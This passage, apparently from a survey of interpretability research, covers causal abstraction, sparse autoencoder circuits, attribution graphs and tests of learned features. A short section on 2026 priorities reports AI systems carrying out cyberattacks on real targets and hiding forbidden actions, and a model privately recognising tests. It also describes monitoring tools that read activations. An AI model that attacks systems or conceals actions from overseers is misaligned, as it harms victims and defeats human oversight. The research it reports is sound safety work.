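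The best evidence that Alpaca used something like a boundary check is that the rotation also worked on new ranges and answer formats. A rotation that only exploited quirks of the training prompts should have failed there. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe later work in which finding such variables helped predict how models would handle variants of a task, including one that gave the price in another currency, such as Turkish lira.

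The study could test only hypotheses the researchers had thought of. Alpaca made errors and the coarse models did not, so it is unclear how much of the remaining mismatch comes from a wrong hypothesis. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect score would not rule out other correct descriptions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* later showed that several algorithms can match the same network, and that one algorithm can match several subspaces.

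### Why unrestricted maps can match any algorithm

Rotations are a narrow class of maps, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function of a layer's activations. They proved that any network then matches any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

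- One could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of text and digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable of the algorithm a place in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

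Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable in practice. For example, they prove that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, almost surely maps different inputs to different activations when its weights are random.

The network that adds three numbers illustrates the proof. Every input has its own activations, so the map can re-code them to make each coordinate identify the whole input. With two coordinates, the base input (1, 2, 3) might become (17, 17) and the source input (4, 6, 9) might become (42, 42). The first coordinate now determines x, y and z, and therefore x + y, so we can declare that it stores x + y.

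Copying that coordinate from source to base gives (42, 17), which no input produces, so we can define the map to translate this pair back into any unused activations. We choose activations that make the network output 13, as the algorithm predicts. To match the rival algorithm that begins with y + z, we would instead choose activations that make the network output 16. We never run out of choices, because uncountably many activations produce each output and the construction needs only countably many.

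The map in this proof is in effect a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from data, so the researchers tried to learn one, using invertible neural networks as maps.

On the task with two pairs of objects, rotations worked well only in the early layers, but the more flexible maps came close to perfect accuracy in every layer. They also exceeded 80% accuracy on a network with random weights. For one algorithm, which copies the first object and does all other computation in the final step, accuracy stayed near 50% even with the flexible maps. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small to fit this algorithm.

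Another experiment used Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from throughout training. The models had to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a drink to", where the answer is "Anna". The coarse algorithm has one yes-or-no variable, which records the order of the names. Models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but those with 31 million and 70 million did not. With a flexible map, the algorithm matched models of every size, and it matched them perfectly when their weights were still random.

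A model with random weights cannot complete these sentences, so the ability must have come from the map. With rotations, accuracy rose roughly in step with the largest model's own performance during training. The flexible maps had also passed an ordinary test on sentences outside their training data, but their accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues trained them on one set of names and tested them on another.

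The choice of which maps to allow between a network's activations and a causal model's variables creates the non-linear representation dilemma. We may miss variables that the network encodes in some other way if we allow only rotations, but if we allow every invertible map, we learn nothing about the network from a perfect match. Researchers who use probes face a similar trade-off, since a powerful enough probe can learn the task by itself.

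### Limits on the map as part of the claim

The theorem rules out the reading of causal abstraction in which a network implements an algorithm whenever some map connects the two. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction needs an assumption about how networks encode information. Geiger, Harding and Icard include such an assumption in their definition, under which a network implements an algorithm relative to a stated class of maps. The claim that Alpaca stores the midpoint of the range in a linear subspace is then falsifiable, and it failed when tested.

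They give a simple example in which the choice of maps decides whether a circuit counts as implementing an algorithm. The algorithm takes two pairs of inputs, checks whether each pair matches, and then checks whether the two results agree. One component of the circuit checks the first pair, but the circuit's output doesn't depend on that component. A second component computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. An invertible map can still translate the circuit's states into the algorithm's, because comparing the first component with the final answer shows whether the second pair matches.

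However, the corresponding interventions are odd. To set the result for the first pair to "no match", we have to change the first component and also rewire the second to output the opposite of whether the second pair matches. Most people would hesitate to say that this circuit implements the algorithm.

Geiger, Harding and Icard are still willing to say so in a minimal sense, because the map shows exactly how to control the circuit. But they argue that such a match lacks explanatory value. We usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do with inputs we have not tried. For example, a child who has learned to compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces should also be able to compare pairs of arrows, if the algorithm correctly describes what the child has learned. The flexible maps for Pythia failed such a test when the names changed, while the rotation for Alpaca passed one when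 the price range changed.

Generalisation seems a better criterion than linearity alone, because linear rotations can overfit too. Geiger, Wu and colleagues found that a rotation could raise interchange accuracy even on a random network, if its hidden layer was far larger than its input. Sutter and colleagues also cite evidence that editing a subspace can change a model's behaviour by activating a pathway parallel to the one being studied, though other researchers attribute this to how the tests were set up. But testing on new inputs only helps if they differ from the old ones in ways that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. New sentences with the same names did not expose the problem with Pythia.

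Starting with linear maps has some independent support. Later layers can easily read information in a linear subspace, and Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no case in which a large pre-trained language model encodes a causal variable non-linearly. Small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, sometimes encode them non-linearly.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as linear. In some language models, the days of the week lie on a circle within a two-dimensional linear subspace. A search for subspaces could find this structure, which a search for single directions would miss. Sutter and colleagues nevertheless treat the circle as evidence of non-linear encoding.

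### Which changes of coordinates preserve a concept

If a concept takes up several dimensions, the coordinates within its subspace may be arbitrary. One training run could describe the circle of weekdays with horizontal and vertical axes, and another with axes tilted by 45 degrees. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, determined which coordinate changes preserve a concept's causal meaning.

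They start with a coarse model that is an exact abstraction of a learned representation. The representation's coordinates fall into separate blocks, each concept depends on one block, and interventions set whole blocks. They then change the coordinates with an invertible function T. After the change, each concept should still depend on its own block of coordinates, and setting a block to fixed values should still set its concept to a fixed value.

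By the theorem, T preserves every abstraction built on those blocks if and only if it can be written as an invertible function within each block, optionally followed by a reordering of the coordinates. If the coordinates are reordered, we must keep track of which block each one came from.

An example with two bits shows what goes wrong when T mixes blocks. Let x₁ and x₂ be separate blocks that represent two separate concepts, and define

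- y₁ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- y₂ = x₂

where ⊕ (exclusive or, or XOR) gives 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal. No information is lost, since x₁ = y₁ ⊕ y₂. But setting x₁ to 0 now means making y₁ equal to whatever y₂ happens to be. This copies one coordinate into another and does not set y₁ to a constant. The first concept also depends on both new coordinates, and the second concept needs y₂ as well, so the two concepts no longer have separate places in the representation.

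We can still make correct predictions in the new coordinates if we allow interventions that depend on the current state. Geiger, Harding and Icard's circuit similarly matched its algorithm through an intervention that rewired a component. We can exclude the XOR change with the stricter requirement that each concept has its own coordinates and that setting a concept to a fixed value means setting its coordinates to fixed values.

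Whole blocks are the stable units because a block set to a fixed value stays fixed under any change of coordinates within it. If we set both coordinates of the weekday circle to the position for Tuesday, the numbers will be different in tilted axes, but they will still be constants and still mean Tuesday. If we set only the horizontal coordinate, the result depends on the current day and may not lie on the circle. In the tilted axes, this same edit changes both coordinates by amounts that depend on the current state. Intervening on total cholesterol alone is incomplete in the same way.

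The same reasoning applies to distributed alignment search. Each of Alpaca's boundary variables occupied a subspace of about 200 to 400 dimensions. Rotating the axes within that subspace would not affect the match, so a researcher should not attach a meaning to any single axis.

The guarantee covers all abstractions at once, so a function outside the permitted class may still preserve a particular one. For example, four bits might form two blocks, with the concepts x₁ ⊕ x₂ and x₃ ⊕ x₄. Replacing x₁ with x₁ ⊕ x₃ and x₂ with x₂ ⊕ x₃ mixes the blocks, but the first concept is unchanged because the two copies of x₃ cancel.

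Zaghw and colleagues illustrated the theorem with autoencoders, which are networks that compress data and reconstruct it. They trained them on artificial data with two known concepts. They edited a concept in one autoencoder by changing a whole block, then translated the edit into the coordinates of other, separately trained autoencoders. Many block values can represent the same concept value, so they chose the one closest to the current state. Of ten additional autoencoders, only four reconstructed the data well enough to include. In those four, the edited outputs had a normalised squared error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for reconstruction without edits.

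The theorem does not resolve the dilemma that Sutter and colleagues describe, because it assumes that the original match between network and coarse model is genuine. It also assumes that the blocks are already known. In the experiment, Zaghw and colleagues built the autoencoders with two blocks and used labelled examples to decide which block represented which concept. They have not yet tested the approach on the activations of a real network, where researchers would have to find the blocks first.

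## Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features

Distributed alignment search starts from a proposed causal model. The alternative is to use the features of a sparse autoencoder as the variables, measure which of them influence an output, and draw a graph from the measurements. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) did this for two small language models. In the same year, Anthropic published a related method that draws a separate graph for each prompt.

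### Features, errors and indirect effects

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is the direction of one feature, and its nonnegative coefficient f measures how active that feature is. Most coefficients are zero for any given token. The vector b is constant, and the error ε is whatever the features don't capture. Including ε makes the equation exact, so Marks and colleagues can treat the features and errors as parts of the network's computation without changing its output, whereas without the errors the graph would describe a degraded version of the network.

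The nodes of the graph are features and errors at particular tokens. To decide which nodes to include, Marks and colleagues measure each one's indirect effect on a number m that summarises the behaviour. For example, the "clean" input might be "The teacher" and the "patch" input "The teachers", with m = log P("are") − log P("is"). The indirect effect of a node a is

IE = m(x_clean | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x_clean)

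This is an interchange intervention on one node, with "The teacher" as the base and "The teachers" as the source.

Suppose a feature for plural nouns has an activation a of 0 on "The teacher" and 2 on "The teachers", and that m = −3 + a + 0.5a² (an invented formula) when the rest of the input is unchanged. Intervening to change a from 0 to 2 raises m from −3 to 1. The indirect effect is 4, which is enough to make "are" more likely than "is".

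An exact calculation needs a separate run for every node, and the autoencoders for the smaller of the two models have more than 600,000 features. Marks and colleagues therefore estimate the effects from gradients. The simplest estimate is

(slope of m at a_clean) × (a_patch − a_clean)

One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all nodes. In the example, the slope at a = 0 is 1, so the estimate is 2. This is half the true effect because the slope increases with a. Averaging the slope over ten points between the two values gives a slope of 2.1 and an estimate of 4.2. Marks and colleagues found the simple estimate accurate for most nodes but too low in the earliest layers, so they used the average slope.

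An edge from node u to a later node d measures how much u affects m through its direct influence on d. The calculation isolates this direct influence by holding every node between u and d at its clean value, just as holding gene B fixed isolates gene A's direct effect on gene C. The estimate is the change in u, times the slope of d with respect to u, times the slope of m with respect to d.

Finally, Marks and colleagues average the effects over many pairs of inputs and delete all nodes and edges whose average effect is below a threshold. The full graph of a neural network is dense, so the resulting graph is sparse because the researchers chose to ignore weak effects, whereas the theory behind the PC algorithm assumes that the true graph is sparse. Cancellation is still a problem. If a feature promotes "are" along one route and suppresses it along another, its indirect effect may be close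 to zero, and the threshold will remove it.

### Circuits for subject–verb agreement

Marks and colleagues tested the method on Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with over two billion. The models had to choose the right verb form in four types of sentence.

| Type of sentence | Example | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | is / are |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | likes / like |
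| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does / do |
| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | has / have |

To find out how much of the behaviour a circuit explains, they ran the network on new sentences with every node outside the circuit set to its average value. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every node set to its average. If m is 4 for the full model, 0 for the empty circuit and 3 for the circuit being tested, the faithfulness is 75%.

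About 100 nodes explained more than half of Pythia's performance, and about 500 did so for Gemma. When Marks and colleagues built circuits from neurons instead, they needed about 1,500 neurons for Pythia and 50,000 for Gemma to explain half. This comparison is tilted towards features, because the feature circuits include error nodes, each of which is a whole vector and can carry far more information than a neuron. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, severely disrupted the models, while removing only the other error nodes did less damage. The scores cover only the later two-thirds of each circuit, because the early layers respond to specific words and the test sentences contained different ones.

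Even a few hundred nodes are hard for a person to interpret, so for sentences with a relative clause, Marks and colleagues chose a higher threshold that left 86 nodes for Pythia and 223 for Gemma. Some of the remaining features detect whether the main noun is singular or plural. Others detect where the relative clause begins and ends, and help carry the noun's number to the end, where a last group promotes the matching verb form. Gemma also has features that track a noun's number until its phrase ends. This explanation is plausible, but each of these smaller circuits has a faithfulness of only 21%.

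Marks and colleagues also built circuits for thousands of behaviours that a clustering algorithm had found in ordinary text. In one cluster, Pythia continues a numbered sequence, such as "Step 4" after three earlier steps. The circuit for this cluster contained two mechanisms. Some features respond to sequences in general, while others detect that a word came before a particular number earlier in the text and promote that number or the next one. A circuit averaged over many prompts can therefore combine mechanisms that operate on different prompts.

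### Removing a gender bias from a classifier

A causal graph should help people change a system in predictable ways. Marks and colleagues tested this with a method called SHIFT, in which a person inspects a classifier's circuit and deletes the features that should not matter for the task.

The classifier had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. A classifier that ignored gender would agree with the gender labels on about 50% of the test biographies.

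The circuits contained 67 features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma. After looking at the texts that activated each feature, the researchers judged 55 and 43 of them, respectively, irrelevant to the profession, including features that promote words associated with women. They set these features to zero and, in a further step, retrained the classifier's final layer on the same biased data.

| Classifier | Pythia: correct profession | Pythia: agrees with gender | Gemma: correct profession | Gemma: agrees with gender |
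|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 67.3% | 82.3% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as training on balanced data, even though it never used that data. Neurons were much less useful. The researchers could not interpret most of them. Even when they used the balanced data to pick the neurons most responsible for the gender bias, deleting those neurons gave an accuracy of only 75.5% for Pythia and 65.1% for Gemma. The neurons that carried information about gender also carried information about the profession.

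This is stronger evidence than a high faithfulness score, because the researchers used the graph to choose an intervention and it had the intended effect on new data. But the people judging the features had designed the biased dataset, so they knew that gender was the problem. Marks and colleagues argue that SHIFT can also remove a bias nobody has identified, which would be more useful, but this experiment did not test that. The comparison with neurons also doesn't show that sparse autoencoders are better than simpler ways of finding directions in the activations.

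### Attribution graphs and the replacement model

Each layer of a language model usually has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes the information at each token separately. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced the MLPs with more interpretable units.

Ameisen and colleagues used a transcoder, which computes an MLP's output from its input through sparse features, instead of a sparse autoencoder. In their version, each feature takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They replaced the language model's MLPs with transcoder features and called the result the replacement model. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token.

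The replacement model only roughly copies the original. For a small research model with 18 layers, the best replacement matched the original's most likely next token on 50% of test prompts, although the test left out prompts where the original gave its top token a very high probability. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They add error terms equal to the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's version, and they fix the attention patterns at their values from the original run.

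With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

(activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

and the target becomes active if the sum of its incoming edges exceeds a threshold. For example, a Texas feature might receive 3 from a Dallas feature with activation 2 and weight 1.5, and another 0.5 from a feature for the word "state". With a threshold of 2, the Dallas feature would be enough to activate it. The resulting network of features, errors, input tokens and possible outputs is an attribution graph.

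Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues remove those with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour. They then group similar features by hand into "supernodes". In one prompt, they grouped three features that responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, because the answer depended only on the word starting with D.

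The local replacement model always gives the same output as the original model on the prompt it was built for, because its error terms correct any difference. Matching outputs are not evidence that the two models work the same way, so Ameisen and colleagues treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it by intervening on the original model.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The best-known attribution graph comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answered "Austin". It could have used a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, or first identified the state as Texas and then found its capital.

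According to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the graph has a path for each part of the question. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals in general. The Texas and capital features together promote "Austin", partly through features specific to that answer. The graph has a weaker direct edge from the Dallas features to the Austin features, so the model seems to use a memorised link as well.

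If the model works out the state first, replacing its Texas features with another state's should change the answer to that state's capital. The researchers recorded the features for other places on similar prompts, then reran the Dallas prompt, suppressing the Texas features and activating the recorded ones.

| Prompt that supplied the features | Features activated in place of Texas | New answer |
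|---|---|---|
| The state containing Oakland | California | Sacramento |
| The state containing Savannah | Georgia | Atlanta |
| The province containing Vancouver | British Columbia | Victoria |
| The country containing Shanghai | China | Beijing |
| The empire containing Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | Constantinople |

These results are good evidence that the model has a variable for the place whose capital it must name. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce "Sacramento" when researchers change only the Texas features. The test resembles the interchange interventions on Alpaca, but here the researchers found the variable by examining the graph, without having to guess it beforehand.

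However, the match with a simple causal model is not exact. Features for some places outside the United States needed stronger activation than the state features did, so the researchers were setting the variable to a value that the network would not normally compute. They suggest that such places fit less naturally into the mechanism that handles states.

### From one prompt to many

An attribution graph is more context-specific than a CStree or a labelled graph. An edge in a CStree describes every case in which one or two recorded variables have particular values, such as rain in the garden. An attribution graph describes only a single prompt, including the attention patterns it produces. The Dallas graph does not describe how the model answers the same question about Oakland, although a similar graph may do so.

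A CStree needs many samples, and its edges may be wrong because of chance or hidden causes. An attribution graph needs only one prompt, because the researchers know the network's weights and can calculate each edge directly. But they don't have a label for when each edge is present. The feature's activation threshold provides part of that label. If a Texas feature receives far less input than it needs to become active, a small change in any one source has no effect on it. The condition is seldom as simple as "rain", though, because it depends on the sum of all the inputs.

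One could collect the graphs for thousands of prompts and merge them, but the number of different graphs would grow as quickly as the number of regimes in Rabel and Runge's argument. Storing each edge once, with the conditions under which it is active, would be more efficient. That requires weights that don't depend on the prompt, a rule that predicts the attention patterns, and supernodes that mean the same thing everywhere. Grouping the three "digital" features into a supernode worked for a prompt about initials but might not for one about electronics.

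Ameisen and colleagues calculated weights that are the same for all prompts. The "virtual weight" between two features measures how strongly the output of one matches the input direction of the other, leaving out effects that pass through attention or other features. But millions of features share a space with far fewer dimensions, so their directions must overlap. Many pairs have large virtual weights even though they are never active together, and these connections, known as interference, have no effect on what the model does.

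One remedy is to adjust each virtual weight V for how the features behave on real text:

V · E(a_s · a_t) / E(a_t)

Here a_s and a_t are the source and target activations, and E( ) is an average over many tokens. A pair with a weight of 5 scores 0 if the two features are never active together. A pair with a weight of 0.5 scores 2 if the source's average activation, weighted by the target's, is 4. Ameisen and colleagues found that the highest-scoring connections of an example feature made much more sense than those with the largest virtual weights.

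The adjusted score can hide real effects because it mixes a causal quantity with an associational one. Suppose a source has a weight of −5 and always switches the target off. The two features are never active together, so the pair scores 0. As with the thermostat, a strong causal effect leaves no positive association in the data. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the score handles inhibition poorly and can also give very small weights too much importance.

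Another remedy is to study a narrow set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only features active on at least ten. Most of the remaining connections were interpretable. Some features detect one of the numbers being added, others combine the last digits (for example, a 6 and a 9), and others represent the sum. Separate paths estimate the sum and find its last digit.

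They tested this on 36 + 59. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had kept the tens digit but added 9 to 9. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should likewise have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. The two paths therefore seem to be separate, but the exact effect of an intervention is harder to predict.

Of these examples, the addition circuit is the closest to a graph learned for a whole context. It covers 10,000 prompts, but the researchers chose the context, "adding two small numbers", and the circuit includes only direct connections between features. A more general circuit is hard to recover because the weights between features interfere, and Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that this would happen even with a perfect set of features.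 They scored every virtual weight in a one-layer model by how much it affects the output and whether it helps or harms the model's performance. If researchers could reliably identify the interference, they might be able to remove it and recover a sparse circuit that holds for every prompt.

### What the graphs miss

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. The published examples, such as the Dallas prompt, are mostly successes. Even the graphs for these examples leave out part of the computation.

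Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph can show what information moved from one token to another but not why it moved. For example, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", but the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by directing attention to the other words, which the method cannot detect. The interventions in *Circuit Tracing* also kept attention fixed, so they could not reveal this kind of effect either.

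*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. A model's attention from one token to another depends on how well a "query" vector at the first token matches a "key" vector at the second. If both vectors are sums of features, the match is a sum over pairs of features, so each pair's contribution can be calculated. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) replaced the attention as well as the MLPs of GPT-2, an early language model, with transcoders.

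Error terms are a more basic problem. An error node in an attribution graph has no incoming edges, so causes can't be traced back past it. Error nodes resemble the noise terms in a structural causal model, except that noise terms are usually independent. Errors in different layers depend on the same earlier activations, so they can act like hidden common causes. In the largest transcoder for Haiku, the normalised reconstruction error was about 22%.

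Removing weak nodes from a graph increases the share of the input that it leaves unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues measure a graph's completeness by how much of the input to its important nodes comes from features in the graph. One graph for an acronym had a completeness of 87% with 236 nodes and 70% with 55 nodes, the size their default settings produce. The smaller graph is easier to read, but it leaves 30% of the input unexplained.

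The features that remain may also interact differently from the parts of the original network. Across many pairs of features, the influence predicted by the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of deleting the earlier feature in the original model, which is high enough for finding promising hypotheses. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and the original, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged increasingly in later layers.

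Some of the differences come from the design that makes the graphs readable. On a prompt asking which country Copenhagen is in, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features and showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer and hid this interaction. If the original model works through such a chain, the shorter graph misrepresents the mechanism.

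Other researchers have checked and extended these results. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that produces attribution graphs for models with publicly available weights. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. They compare the work to biology because nobody designed the mechanisms they study.

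### The change of priorities in 2026

This research originally aimed to break a network into interpretable parts and describe how they produce all of its behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from this aim by December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help to make advanced AI safe.

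Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within 18 months. The team also changed focus because newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less about how they reached an answer. Another reason is that Claude and other systems have carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

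For these purposes, the team has had more success translating activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes represented the situation as a test without saying so in its output. Such descriptions can be useful without a causal graph, but they don't specify which variables produced the output or what changing them would do. Training directly rewards accurate reconstruction but not true explanations, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, but considers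 them too unreliable to be the main defence.

Cammarata has not given up on a full account. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, he argues that using learned features was largely unnecessary. He reports that most neurons are now understandable, even in very large models, and proposes building circuits from the neurons themselves.

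## Tests of whether learned features are the right units

The circuits described so far treat each learned feature as a variable, although Cammarata would use neurons, and alignment search uses whatever subspace best fits a hypothesis. The earlier cases suggest four requirements for a feature that is to serve as a variable in a causal model:

- Training again, with a different random start or dictionary size, should recover the same feature.
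- The feature should not bundle together parts that have different effects, as total cholesterol does.
- Researchers should be able to change it without changing other concepts.
- Changing it should have the effects that its label implies.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Researchers have to choose how many features a sparse autoencoder learns in its dictionary. If a network had one natural list of features, a larger dictionary should contain everything in a smaller one, plus features the smaller one had no room for. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) used two techniques to compare dictionaries of different sizes.

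The first test, stitching, moves features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some can replace a feature in the smaller dictionary that behaves similarly. Others improve the reconstruction when added, so they carry information that the smaller dictionary lacked. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) reports that about a third of the larger dictionary's features were missing from the smaller one.

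The other technique trains a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It often expressed a feature from a large dictionary as a combination of features from a smaller one. *Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues) gives the example of an "Einstein" feature that breaks down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

The missing features are not a serious problem by themselves, because an incomplete list of features can still be correct. The decomposition matters more for a causal model, because if deleting the Einstein feature changes an answer, the effect may come from any of its three parts, and the label doesn't identify which one. Whether to use one variable or three depends on the outcome, as it did for cholesterol. Leask and colleagues recommend either looking for such units with other methods or choosing the dictionary size that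 suits the task.

Sparsity excludes many rotations of a set of features, so Lin and Liu go too far when they conclude that without a canonical set, the choice is arbitrary up to rotation. Suppose every activation uses only one of two perpendicular features. After a 45-degree rotation, the features can still describe every activation, but each description needs both of them. Sparsity helps much less in choosing between rotations when features regularly occur together.

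### Feature splitting and absorption

Suppose a network represents a dog as "pet" plus "dog" and a cat as "pet" plus "cat". A dictionary with these three features needs two of them to reconstruct each animal, while a dictionary with only "pet and dog" and "pet and cat" does so equally well with one. Training favours fewer active features, so the general pet feature may disappear, which is called feature splitting.

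In a related problem called absorption, the pet feature still exists but does not activate for dogs, because the dog feature also carries the pet information. A researcher who deletes the pet feature would see no effect on sentences about dogs and might wrongly conclude that the network does not use the concept of a pet there.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) reports splitting in an embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. The table shows how often the broadest feature for the initial letter "a" was active on inputs beginning with each of four letter pairs.

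| Features in the dictionary | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, narrower features for "ab", "ap" and "as" activated on most of those inputs instead of the broad feature. The largest dictionary had both the broad feature and the narrow ones. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use as many active features per input as the largest one. Much of the splitting may therefore come from too tight a limit on active features.

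In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) try to correct absorption during training. Their method repeatedly identifies which features are special cases of others, then moves the shared content from each narrow feature back to the broader ones. They report that adding or deleting the resulting features had stronger effects than doing the same to ordinary features.

### Comparisons with partly random autoencoders

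Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee that a sparse autoencoder has learned the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four types of sparse autoencoder on these data and gave each the correct number of features and sparsity.

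TopK, the type that allows a fixed number of active features for every input, recovered 99.9% of the directions when all were equally common. The other three types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions, and one of them found only three out of 3,200. In a more realistic version, some directions were much more common than others. All four types then explained 71% of the variance, but TopK found only 43% of the directions and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

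The true features of a real language model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with three handicapped versions:

- **Fixed directions.** Every feature has a random direction, and training can only adjust when the feature is active.
- **Fixed triggers.** Random weights determine which inputs activate a feature, and training can only adjust its threshold and direction.
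- **Nearly fixed directions.** Each direction can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

Most of these autoencoders were trained on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features. The table shows results on two of the measures for two types of autoencoder. The editing score measures how well the features can be used to change one fact without changing others.

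| Measure | Fully trained | Nearly fixed directions | Fixed directions | Fixed triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 85% | 79% | 58% | 60% |
| Editing score | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0.73 to 0.78 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.63 |

A third measure estimated how well people could interpret the features. One language model described each feature from the texts that activated it, and another used the description to predict which new texts would activate it. These predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained features and 88% for those with nearly fixed directions. Only about 30% of the features with fixed triggers scored above 70%.

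The fourth measure was how well the single best feature predicted a concept such as sentiment or language. In one comparison, the fully trained and fixed-direction versions both scored 70%, and the fixed-trigger version scored 65%. Guessing would score 50%. Among tens of thousands of features, a few will match almost any concept by chance.

The version with nearly fixed directions came closest to normal training, but its features are far from random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with an unrelated, meaningful direction, while two random directions in this layer typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The restriction therefore leaves plenty of room for learning. The two fully fixed versions are better tests of what can be achieved by chance, and both were clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. Korznikov and colleagues present the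 results as a criticism of the measures, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

### Changing one concept at a time

The editing test checks whether concepts can be changed separately. Researchers replace some of the features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", aiming to change the model's answer about the country to Japan while keeping its answer about the language as French. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and at preserving the others. Researchers use examples to find which features to swap, so a high score shows that some group of features controls the fact, but not that any single feature does.

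The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), published by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues in 2025, compares methods by how well they locate the variables of a given causal model. Alignment search did best, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons. Alignment search had an advantage because it can shape a subspace to fit the hypothesis, whereas an autoencoder's features are fixed beforehand. It is harder to explain why the features did no better than neurons. Marks and colleagues had found features much more useful than neurons for removing a gender bias, but their method relied on people understanding the units, which MIB does not require.

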